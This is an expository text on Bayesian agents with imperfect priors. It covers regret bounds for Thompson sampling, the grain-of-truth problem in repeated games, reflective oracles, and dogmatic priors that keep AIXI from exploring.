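Consider a news website that recommends articles to new visitors. It has perhaps ten chances before a visitor leaves, and it has seen many visitors before, so it has a prior over their tastes that is roughly right. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, ask how much such an agent loses if the weights are slightly off. Nature draws an environment from the true prior, and the agent runs Thompson sampling for H steps with a different one. The distance between the priors is their *total variation* ε, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For example, priors of 0.5 and 0.45 on a good machine are 0.05 apart. If the expected rewards of any two actions differ by at most B, the wrong prior costs the agent at most

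2H²εB

in expected total reward, compared with Thompson sampling under the true prior. This holds for any pair of priors and any number of actions.

The factor of H² comes from multiplying the chance that the two agents' histories differ by the loss that can follow. At any given step, the two priors lead to posteriors that differ by at most 2ε on average. The posteriors may differ far more after some records, but those records are rare and carry little weight in the average. Thompson sampling chooses its action using a single draw from the posterior, so the two agents' action probabilities also differ by at most 2ε on average. Over H steps, the chance that their histories differ is then at most 2Hε. If they do, the agent with the wrong prior can lose up to B on each of the H steps, so its expected loss is at most 2H²εB.

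With B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 out of a possible 10 at H = 10, and 20 out of a possible 100 at H = 100. At H = 500 the bound reaches 500, the most the agent could have earned, so it guarantees nothing for H ≥ 500.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which Thompson sampling loses about H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound, so a better proof could not lower that bound much. Their construction needs far more actions than steps, and an ε much smaller than 1/H. The loss is the same as if the two agents diverged with probability ε at each step, and diverging lost a full unit of reward on every remaining step, which is H/2 steps on average.

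The bound also requires the algorithm to be stable, meaning that its action probabilities change only slightly when the posterior changes slightly. Simchowitz and colleagues call an algorithm *n-Monte Carlo* if the change in its action probabilities is at most n times the change in the posterior, and their general bound is 2nH²εB. Thompson sampling has n = 1, and any rule that acts on k draws from the posterior has n of at most k. They contrast these with an algorithm that always pulls a certain lever if the prior gives any probability to that lever being best, so raising that probability from zero to one in a billion completely changes what the algorithm does.

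An exactly Bayes-optimal agent isn't stable in this sense. In the earlier two-pull problem, where the safe machine paid 0.6, it tried the unknown machine if its prior on "good" was 0.458 and refused if it was 0.456. It doesn't need stability, because it switches where the two policies are equally good. If rewards lie between 0 and B, changing the prior by ε changes the average value of any fixed policy by at most εHB. So the best policy under the wrong prior falls short of the best policy under the right one by at most 2εHB, which grows linearly with H, not quadratically.

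| Steps H | Bound for Thompson sampling, 2H² · 0.001 | Loss in the worst known cases, about H² · 0.001/2 | Bound for the exact Bayes-optimal policy, 2H · 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 500 (no guarantee) | outside the construction | 1 |

An agent that solves the belief process exactly is much less sensitive to a slightly wrong prior than the bound for a popular approximation would suggest, which supports the view that learning is planning. In most problems, though, nobody can compute the exact solution.

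Simchowitz and colleagues point out that over very long horizons, data can outweigh the prior, so the agent needs only a grain of truth and the size of ε hardly matters. This argument doesn't help a website that makes ten recommendations per visitor, because ten rounds are too few for data to overcome a bad prior. The earlier bound is useful there, but over a million pulls it exceeds the agent's total reward and is uninformative.

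All the bounds based on ε average over environments drawn from the true prior, so they are more useful for an agent that meets many environments than for one that meets only one. Suppose one machine in a thousand has a success rate of 0.65, the rest are split evenly between 0.9 and 0.2, and the agent's prior leaves out 0.65. The two priors are only 0.001 apart. Over 100 pulls, the agent loses at most 15 on the rare machine, which adds at most 0.015 to its average loss. But an agent that has the rare machine can still lose the full 15. If there is only one world, and the agent's prior gives it weight w, the "true prior" puts all its probability on that world and ε is 1 − w, so the bound is useless unless the agent was nearly certain of the truth to begin with.

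### Priors learned from training tasks

Where would a designer find a prior that is within 0.001 of the true one? One option is to estimate it from earlier tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues study an agent that spends a number of training tasks exploring, fits a prior to the results, and then uses that prior on new tasks. If each lever pays 1 or 0 and the success rates follow independent beta distributions (a standard two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1), the number of tasks that suffices grows like

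A² · ln(A/δ) / ε²,

where A is the number of levers and δ is the chance that the estimate misses its target. To keep the bound of 2H²εB at a fixed level, ε has to shrink like 1/H², so the number of tasks grows like H⁴. Doubling the length of each task means sixteen times as much training for the same guarantee. If the success rates are related to each other, the prior is harder to learn. For Gaussian rewards with unknown correlations between the levers, the number of tasks grows like A⁴.

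In one simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues used six levers in two correlated groups of three, and each task allowed only ten pulls. They found that an agent that estimated the correlations as well as each lever's average reward could perform significantly better than one that estimated only the averages. An agent that knows the groups can judge all three levers in a group by pulling one, which matters when pulls are so limited.

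The guarantee assumes the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. If the two distributions are η apart and the estimation error is ε, the total distance can be as large as ε + η, and more training reduces only ε. At H = 10 with B = 1, an estimation error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.2. A shift of 0.05 between training and deployment raises the bound to 10.2, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 10.

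The same assumption underlies agents that learn their prior implicitly, by training a neural network on many tasks. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2021) train a network to keep an approximate belief about its current task, with the aim of Bayes-optimal exploration. In one of their environments, treasure is hidden in tall grass. The agent can search the grass, or it can first climb a mountain to see where the treasure is and then walk straight to it. It is trained on many treasure locations to earn a high expected reward on new tasks from the same distribution. This distribution therefore serves as the agent's implicit prior.

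Suppose someone then deploys such an agent where the treasure is buried and the view from the mountain shows nothing. An exact Bayesian whose hypotheses gave this view a small probability would move towards whichever familiar task explained it best, as in Berk's theorem. If every hypothesis gave the view zero probability, Bayes' rule would be undefined because it would divide by zero. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the posterior to be anything after such a history. A trained network still produces some action, but its training did not select for a good one, because no training task led to that observation. Its failure may therefore not resemble that of a Bayesian with the wrong prior.

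A learned prior can fail without any shift in the distribution if the training tasks are too few. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues give one example of this in *Why Generalization in RL Is Difficult* (2021), where an agent guesses what a picture shows until it is right, with a penalty for every error. The agent can learn every answer for the training pictures, so the best policy there names one label with full confidence. If that policy misreads a new picture, it keeps repeating its first wrong guess. An agent that allowed for uncertainty would rule out that label and try another.

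The training procedure in effect used the list of training pictures as its prior, which gives any new picture a probability of zero. If no single task has positive probability under the true distribution, a prior over any finite list of tasks is at total variation distance 1 from it, the maximum, however long the list is. The beta and Gaussian priors avoid this problem because their designers assumed a shape for the distribution in advance, which spreads probability over tasks that nobody has seen. To address the problem, Ghosh and colleagues trained several policies on different samples of the training tasks and pushed them towards agreement. This made the agents more cautious where the samples supported different answers, and it improved their scores on unseen levels of several video games.

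## When the environment contains other learning agents

When the environment contains other learning agents, it is hard to include the true environment in a prior, even for a designer with plenty of data and imagination. For one player in a game, the environment is the rules plus the other players' strategies (game theory's term for policies). Those strategies depend on what the other players expect, so the prior has to cover agents that have their own priors about that player.

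### Two players who each expect a coin

In *matching pennies*, Ann and Ben simultaneously show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, independently in every round. Each initially considers all values of that probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If a player has seen the other show heads k times in n rounds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for heads in the next round, and the player picks the best reply to that forecast. The survey article *Belief Learning* describes this as a Bayesian version of *fictitious play*, the most studied model of its kind.

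If both show heads whenever their forecast is exactly 1/2, Ann shows heads three times and then tails seven times. Ben shows heads once, tails five times, and then heads again from the seventh round. Before the tenth round Ann gives heads a probability of 5/11, although Ben is certain to show it. Her prior covers every possible coin, but Ben, like Ann, picks whichever side his own forecast makes the better choice. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, compares this to each player being certain of being the more sophisticated of the two.

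A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal odds. Foster and Young (2001) point out in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that the long-run frequencies under fictitious play approach this equilibrium. Someone who counted only how often Ann and Ben each played heads would think they were tossing fair coins, even though neither ever learns to forecast the other.

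Giving the players a longer list of strategies doesn't obviously help. If each believes that the other remembers only the last k rounds, the best reply requires remembering more than k. Ann could run a copy of Ben's program to see what he will do, but if Ben's program does the same with hers, neither ever finishes. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a class of strategies, preferably a large one, that contains the Bayes-optimal replies to priors over that same class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. This isn't a problem if the agent is alone, but two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

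### A small class that works

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave an example in their 1993 paper *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at every step to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. The class consists of the strategies g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, together with g∞. Strategy gₜ cooperates before step t and defects from then on, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects forever after. Strategy g∞ never defects first.

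Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and a player's prior puts nearly all its weight on g₁₀ and g∞. If both players have cooperated so far, the player has three plans worth considering at step 9:

| Plan from step 9 | Value if the other plays g∞ | Value if the other plays g₁₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Defect at once | 13 | 13 |
| Cooperate once more, then defect | 14.7 | 12 |
| Cooperate until the other defects | 30 | 11.1 |

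If the player gives g∞ a probability above about 0.1, it should play g∞ and keep cooperating. Below that, it should play g₉ and defect one step before the other player might. Both replies are in the class, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the class contains a best reply for any prior over it. Once someone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, and the best reply is to defect forever too. Two Bayesian players whose priors give every gₜ some weight therefore either cooperate forever or both defect from some step on.

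Leike and colleagues point out that adding just one strategy to the class can leave a player's best response outside it. That strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player might now defect at step 9 for fear that the other is playing g₁₀, then cooperate as a peace offering in case the other is playing tit-for-tat, and no strategy in the enlarged class does both.

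### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer proved a theorem about repeated games in which every player sees all past moves, maximises its expected discounted payoff, and knows its own payoffs but not necessarily the other players'. Each player's beliefs must satisfy absolute continuity with respect to the strategies actually in use, and a grain of truth about the other players' strategies is enough for this. Then for any ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategy. Because each player already replies optimally to its forecasts, the main step is the merging of opinions, which makes those forecasts accurate.

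*Belief Learning* notes, however, that the equilibrium is one of the whole repeated game, which may have a great many equilibria if players are patient, including mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. One player may also stay wrong forever about how the other would react to moves the first never makes. So the players' moves come to look like equilibrium play, but their full strategies need not be an equilibrium.

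The theorem also implies that in matching pennies, players with a grain of truth must end up behaving as if at random. This is puzzling because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. But if both players used deterministic rules and learned to forecast each other, the one who was losing would change its move. So either their beliefs lead both to randomise, or at least one of them lacked a grain of truth.

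### Nachbar's evil twins

John Nachbar argued that ordinary classes of strategies have the second problem. He published a first version of his theorem in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) and a more general one in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005). The later theorem has three conditions on the strategies that the players consider possible:

- *learnability*: if both players use strategies from these sets, each learns to forecast the other's moves;
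- *diversity*: if a set contains a strategy, it also contains certain simple variations of it, and the two players' sets are similarly rich;
- *consistency*: each player's set contains a best reply to that player's own belief.

Nachbar proved that for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy all three. Wyeth and colleagues describe these as games where neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives, and where a player who must commit to an action first can guarantee only a strictly lower payoff than one who replies. Matching pennies meets this condition, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because defecting is always better within a single round. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out Kalai and Lehrer's example.

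The proof pairs each strategy with what Nachbar calls an *evil twin*. For any deterministic strategy of Ann's, the twin is the strategy for Ben that always shows the opposite side, so that Ann loses every round. If Ann could learn to forecast the twin, she would see that she could win every round by switching, so her original strategy can't have been optimal. Tossing a fair coin also has an evil twin, which is to show heads every time, because Ann would stop tossing if she noticed the pattern. A diverse set contains the twins of its strategies, since they are hardly more complicated than the original strategies. If the set is also learnable, every strategy in it is suboptimal, and consistency fails.

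Any two of the conditions are easy to satisfy together. The set of all coins is learnable and diverse, but best replies lie outside it. The set of all strategies is diverse and contains every best reply, but no prior over it lets the players learn every pair of strategies they might use. If each player is certain from the start that the other will play its part in a particular equilibrium, their beliefs are learnable and consistent but not diverse, so the players have nothing to learn.

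Nachbar's 1997 paper left open the case where players randomise and also settle for nearly optimal strategies. The 2005 theorem shows that the difficulty remains in this case, provided the strategies are close enough to optimal. The theorem doesn't imply that players fail to reach equilibrium. According to *Belief Learning*, variants of fictitious play converge in many games even though players' beliefs are inconsistent. Norman (2022) argues that learnability is too strong a requirement, because convergence only requires players to learn to forecast optimal play, not everything in the set. He shows that this weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games Nachbar covers, including coordination games, where players want to match each other's choices.

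### Payoffs that nobody else knows

Foster and Young proved a different impossibility result, which assumes that players optimise exactly but puts no restrictions on their beliefs, learning rules or patience. Their example is matching pennies with varied prizes. If both coins show heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If the coins differ, Ann owes Ben a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Formally, each payoff is the standard one plus a small random amount, drawn before the first round from a continuous distribution that both players know. The payoffs then stay fixed, and each player learns only its own but sees all moves.

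Suppose first that Ben cares only about the current round. He then has reason to randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him. For any given forecast, such as a 0.127 probability that Ann plays heads, this requires his payoffs to satisfy a precise equation. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy any given equation of this kind with probability zero. The history and Ben's initial beliefs determine his forecast, so each possible history gives only one equation. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories after ten rounds, and only countably many over all rounds. So with probability 1 Ben always makes a definite choice, and so does Ann. If both also made accurate forecasts, the one about to lose would choose differently. In every round, at least one forecast must therefore be badly wrong.

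James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for short-sighted players. Foster and Young extend the conclusion to players who plan ahead and can use more elaborate strategies to learn about each other. In these games, with probability 1, some player never learns to predict the others' behavior, and play doesn't converge to equilibrium. According to the published abstract, these failures occur in a positive fraction of rounds, not in every round.

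This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because their theorem requires a grain of truth that these players lack. If only finitely many payoffs were possible and each had positive probability, Kalai and Lehrer's reasoning would apply, and players with learnable best replies would come to randomise evenly. The result also depends on exact optimisation. A player who accepted any payoff within ε of the best could randomise whenever heads and tails were nearly equal in value. *Belief Learning* notes that even with exact optimisation, Ben's definite choices can look random to Ann, because she never learns his payoffs precisely enough to work out his next move.

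### Asking an oracle about oneself

A class that solves the grain-of-truth problem has to let programs reason about programs that reason about them. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle* for this purpose and applied it to one-off games. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. A reflective oracle takes a program T that may use random numbers, an input x and a fraction p, and answers whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

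The program T may itself query the oracle, and randomised answers keep this from producing a paradox. Suppose T asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make T output 0, and always answering no would make it output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case where the oracle is allowed to randomise. No other probability works. If the oracle answered yes with probability 0.6, for example, T would output 1 with probability 0.4, and the oracle would have to answer no every time.

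The oracle also has leeway with programs that can run forever without output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle treats its probability of outputting 1 as some number between 0.3 and 0.5. All later answers about that program and input must agree with this number. Every program's probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 then sum to 1, and other programs can find them by questioning the oracle repeatedly, without running the program. Ten questions, each halving the range, locate a probability to within a thousandth.

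Leike and colleagues use this to build a class that contains its own Bayes-optimal policies. The class consists of every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. A Bayesian player needs the mixture of all such programs, which another such program can compute by querying the oracle for the probabilities. The player also needs the value of each action under the mixture, which it can estimate to any precision by planning far enough ahead, because discounting makes the remote future negligible.

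The last step is choosing the better action, and here an ordinary program can get stuck. If two actions have exactly the same value, no finite precision will ever show that they are tied. The player therefore constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)/2,

where each V is a value between 0 and 1, and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. With values of 0.62 and 0.58 the probability is 0.52, and the answer is yes, so the player shows heads. If the values are equal, any answer leads to an optimal choice. The optimal policy is thus another program that consults the oracle, and it belongs to the class. When two actions tie, the oracle may also randomise its answer, which is how Bayesian players can come to mix heads and tails in matching pennies.

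### Why the impossibility results don't apply

Wyeth and colleagues explain why neither theorem applies to the reflective class. Part of Nachbar's diversity condition, called *purity*, requires that for every randomised strategy in the set there is a deterministic one whose every move has some minimum probability under the randomised strategy. The reflective class does not meet this requirement. A counterexample is the policy that at step t asks the oracle what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class is on the list, and at the corresponding step it picks a move that the contrary policy never makes. The class is otherwise diverse, since it contains every computable modification of its policies.

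Foster and Young's argument fails because the class is countable, so it can't include payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has some influence over the values, because the mixture contains programs that sometimes never stop, and the way the oracle fills in their missing probabilities can make heads and tails worth the same to a player.

### Known games and unknown games

The solution's guarantees depend on whether the players know which game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two versions of the grain-of-truth property, both of which require a Bayes-optimal policy to belong to the class. The weak version also requires absolute continuity. The strong version instead requires the prior to put positive weight on the true environment, meaning the game together with the other players.

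The weak version is enough for a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy within the class that dominates all the others, as a mixture dominates its candidates. When players use this policy to forecast each opponent, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, and the players approach an ε-Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues said in 2016 that this followed immediately, but Wyeth and colleagues found that they had neither constructed the class of strategies nor proved the result. Wyeth and colleagues also corrected the 2016 paper's claim that each player must know the others are Bayesian.

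In an unknown game, Bayes-optimal players can fail even when their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues show this in matching pennies with players who know neither the rules nor that they have an opponent. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Ben always shows heads, so she wins two rounds in three and he wins one. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each one's prior gives a high probability to earning nothing from then on if they deviate. Neither ever deviates, so neither finds out that this is wrong.

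To get around this, Leike and colleagues replace Bayes-optimal players with players that use Thompson sampling, whose random draws lead them to try things that a Bayes-optimal player with such a prior would avoid. A separate theorem guarantees that, in every environment in the class, Thompson sampling does as well on average as an informed player in the long run. The Thompson sampling policy is also in the class, provided the prior weights add up to 1 and a program with the oracle can compute them. If all players use it, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1. This holds for any game that a computer could run, including games that aren't repeated.

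### What the oracle costs

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one. At stage k the program has provisional answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks that the answers break no rule. Then it tries to answer one more question, and if no answer works, it goes back and revises earlier ones. It revises each answer only finitely often, so the answers eventually settle.

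The program can never determine when it has made its last revision. If it stops after a year, its answers may be nearly right or completely wrong, and no error bound shows which. The convergence theorems apply only to players who act on the final answers, not provisional ones.

The players must also share an oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they handle ties and programs that never stop, and each oracle defines its own class of policies. If Ann and Ben used different oracles, Ben's policy might fall outside Ann's class. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a common oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that it might suit members of one culture or the parts of a single mind. Nachbar had concluded that beliefs can be learnable and consistent only if they already include some of the equilibrium. The shared oracle can be seen as supplying that part of the equilibrium, because it settles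 all the players' circular beliefs consistently before the game starts.

The forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* proposes infra-Bayesianism as another possible solution, because it would let a player hold a true hypothesis about an opponent that is too complicated to model in full.

### Agents that also predict themselves

So far each player has had a prior over the other players but has treated its own policy as separate. Meulemans and colleagues give the agent a prior over whole *universes*, each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent then predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and can treat its actions as evidence about what others will do.

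This matters most when the other agents resemble the agent itself. Suppose an AI system plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used earlier. If it thinks the copy will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 4(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates whenever p is above 2/3. The standard objection is that the system's choice has no causal effect on the copy, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues side with *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent takes it.

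Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents with a universal prior will expect other agents to resemble them, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. If a player's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The prior therefore gives the copies roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. The agents use reflective oracles to secure a grain of truth, and then converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, so Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion depends on players treating their own choices as independent of everyone else's.

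Without an oracle, an agent that predicts itself faces a new form of the grain-of-truth problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that applies Solomonoff's prior to its actions and percepts together. The agent's own planning is harder to compute than anything the prior covers, so the prior may omit the agent. They therefore ask what the agent can learn if its actions follow the worst possible pattern.

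Wyeth and Hutter apply Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's results on universal prediction to an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the reward always equals the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule, although a person would spot it within a few steps. With the normalised version of the prior, the agent learns every deterministic environment, whatever its actions. Whether this also holds for random environments is an open question. It is also unclear how much the failure matters in practice, since an agent choosing its own actions might never produce the bad sequences. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle avoids the problem because its own policy is in the class, but Wyeth and Hutter consider its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation.

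## Whether a Bayes-optimal agent explores enough

In the unknown version of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each had a grain of truth and still won far fewer rounds than they could have. A single agent with two slot machines can fail in the same way. The safe machine pays 0.6, and the second machine pays 1 with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, but the agent now plays forever with γ = 0.9. The safe machine is worth 6, and a good second machine is worth 9.

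To make trying as attractive as possible, assume that one pull of the second machine reveals which kind it is. If the agent gives "good" a probability of p, then trying once and keeping the better machine is worth

9p + (1 − p) · (0.2 + 0.9 · 6) = 5.6 + 3.4p.

This is more than 6 only if p is above 2/17, or about 0.118. (Real pulls reveal less, which raises the threshold to about 0.17.) An agent with a prior of 0.1 therefore starts with the safe machine. The safe machine's payouts carry no information about the second machine, so the agent's belief stays at 0.1 and it never tries the second machine. If the second machine is good, the agent earns 6, while an informed agent would earn 9.

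A more patient agent explores at lower priors. With γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to 1/76, but an agent with a prior of 0.01 still does not explore.

Economists call this *incomplete learning*. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who chooses between prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. He showed that a seller who experiments optimally may still settle on the wrong price forever, even if the seller's prior favours experimenting at the start. Two sellers with identical priors can therefore end up charging different prices in identical markets, which Rothschild offered as a possible reason why prices vary. In the slot-machine example, an agent that begins at even odds tries the second machine, but if the first pull fails, its probability of "good" drops to 1/9 and it never goes back. A good machine fails on the first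 pull one time in ten.

### The dogmatic prior

A prior of 0.1 on "good" is only slightly too low for the agent to explore, but a broad prior doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs priors that give positive weight to every computable environment and still keep AIXI from exploring.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and scale values so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Take any computable policy π and the mixture ξ for any universal prior. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν in two parts:

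- as long as every action matches π, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ does;
- from the first action that departs from π, ν pays 0 forever.

They then mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

These weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows. ν has 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight and ξ has ε/(1 + ε), or about 99% and 1% when ε = 0.01.

ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the 99% never changes.

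After a history h, following π is worth V(π, ξ | h), since ν and ξ agree about it. Departing from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so in the new mixture it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Whenever π is worth more than ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, because the agent conforms to π to avoid the value of 0 that departing would have in ν, and departs only when π is worth ε or less.

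For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. The policy is worth 1/3, and with ε = 0.01 the agent values any departure from it at less than 0.01. The agent therefore keeps following π and gets a third of the bits right, though it could get half right by guessing at random. A single departure that brought any positive reward would reduce the weight of ν to zero, but the agent never departs from π.

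The new prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps at least ε/2 of its former weight. The change would hardly affect a forecaster, since cutting every weight to 1/200 of its former size adds at most eight mistakes to the bound for noise-free sequences.

### What this does to claims of optimality

Leike and Hutter derive the corollary that, for any computable policy π and any tolerance, some universal prior makes AIXI's value differ from π's by less than the tolerance in every environment. This follows from discounting. With γ = 0.9, for example, 99% of the weight falls on the first 44 steps. There are finitely many histories of that length, so one can choose an ε smaller than the value of π after any of them. AIXI then copies π for 44 steps, and what it does later changes its value by at most 0.01.

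This is awkward for the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. The score is the policy's value in the mixture, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. AIXI also scores badly if its own prior stays the same but the measure's prior puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. Under another universal prior, the policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

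Hutter had also proved that no policy dominates AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that when the class contains all computable environments, no policy is dominated by any other. If policies A and B differ, they choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after A's action and 0 forever after any other. This environment is computable even if neither policy is, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. A does better in it, so B does not dominate A.

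Hutter wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which depends on the universal machine that defines its prior. The conclusion seems right for the class of all computable environments. It does not extend to ergodic MDPs, where Hutter's self-optimising theorem holds for every prior with positive weights if the agent's horizon keeps growing.

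### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter say that the universal machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes those machines. One proposal is to fix a reference machine and accept another machine only if a short program can translate between the two in each direction.

Leike gives upper bounds on how long these translations need to be. Running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the translation needs at most the combined length of the shortest descriptions of the reference machine, π and ε, plus a constant. The description of π is very short if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing", so the rule would exclude dogmatic priors for complicated policies but allow some of the worst ones.

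The rule works better against another of their constructions, the *indifference prior*, which applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All masks are equally likely, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does, and every policy is Bayes-optimal. Running ordinary programs on this machine takes m extra bits, or a million bits for an agent that cares about a million steps.

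Any rule of this kind also depends on the reference machine, which someone has to choose. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by ranking machines by how easily other machines simulate them. The ranking would have required a stable distribution over machines, and he proved that none exists.

A less formal reason to call the dogmatic prior contrived is that it has to give very different weights to two almost equally simple hypotheses, which a designer could reasonably refuse to do. The programs for "any departure from π leads to 0 forever" and "any departure from π leads to 1 forever" are nearly the same length. If a prior gave these two equal weight, and little to anything else, departing from π would have a value of about 1/2.

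But this reply doesn't help with what Orseau calls the "good enough effect", where the agent stops exploring and misses a later improvement. A prior of 0.1 on a slot machine isn't contrived, and Orseau proves that every prior that gives weight to all computable environments fails in at least one of them. Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to show that some priors fail in nearly all computable environments.

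### If the belief is right, so is the refusal

Defenders of Bayes-optimality can accept all of this and still deny that the agent has made a mistake. If one machine in ten really is good, the agent should leave the second machine alone. The table compares policies under the assumption that one pull reveals the truth. The Thompson sampler draws a new sample from its posterior before each pull.

| Policy | Value if the second machine is good | Value if it is bad | Average at prior 0.1 |
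|---|---|---|---|
| Never try it (Bayes-optimal) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Try once, keep the better machine | 9 | 5.6 | 5.94 |
| Thompson sampling | 7.58 | 5.79 | 5.97 |
| Informed-optimal | 9 | 6 | 6.3 |

Agents that try the machine lose 0.06 on average, so refusing is better on average, and the one in ten for whom refusing turns out badly could not have known that in advance. The same defence applies to the dogmatic prior. If an agent had good grounds for a 99% probability that leaving the path means ruin, it would be foolish to leave.

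The argument depends on where the 0.1 comes from. If it summarises records of a thousand similar machines, the defence is convincing. If it is just a default, the agent risks losing 3 for an expected gain of only 0.06, and it will never collect the evidence that could show the default was wrong. A universal prior is closer to a default, since it reflects the choice of a universal Turing machine and no experience of the world. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start exploiting early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. It then lacks the data to correct the prior's bias.

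### Adding exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. To approach the informed-optimal value in every computable environment, an agent must never stop exploring. Leike illustrates this with a path that is closed at first and opens at an unknown step k. For every k there is a computable environment in which the path opens at step k, so an agent that makes its last check at step 1,000 fails in the environment where k is 1,001. Each check may also have to last for the agent's whole *effective horizon*, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the remaining discount weight, because the path may be that long.

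Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does this by switching between two aims. When the agent could expect to learn more than a threshold amount over its horizon, it spends that horizon learning as much as it can. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step. The threshold shrinks towards zero, so the agent doesn't stop exploring too soon. BayesExp is *weakly asymptotically optimal*: with probability 1, its average shortfall from the informed-optimal value goes to zero, provided its horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps it has taken.

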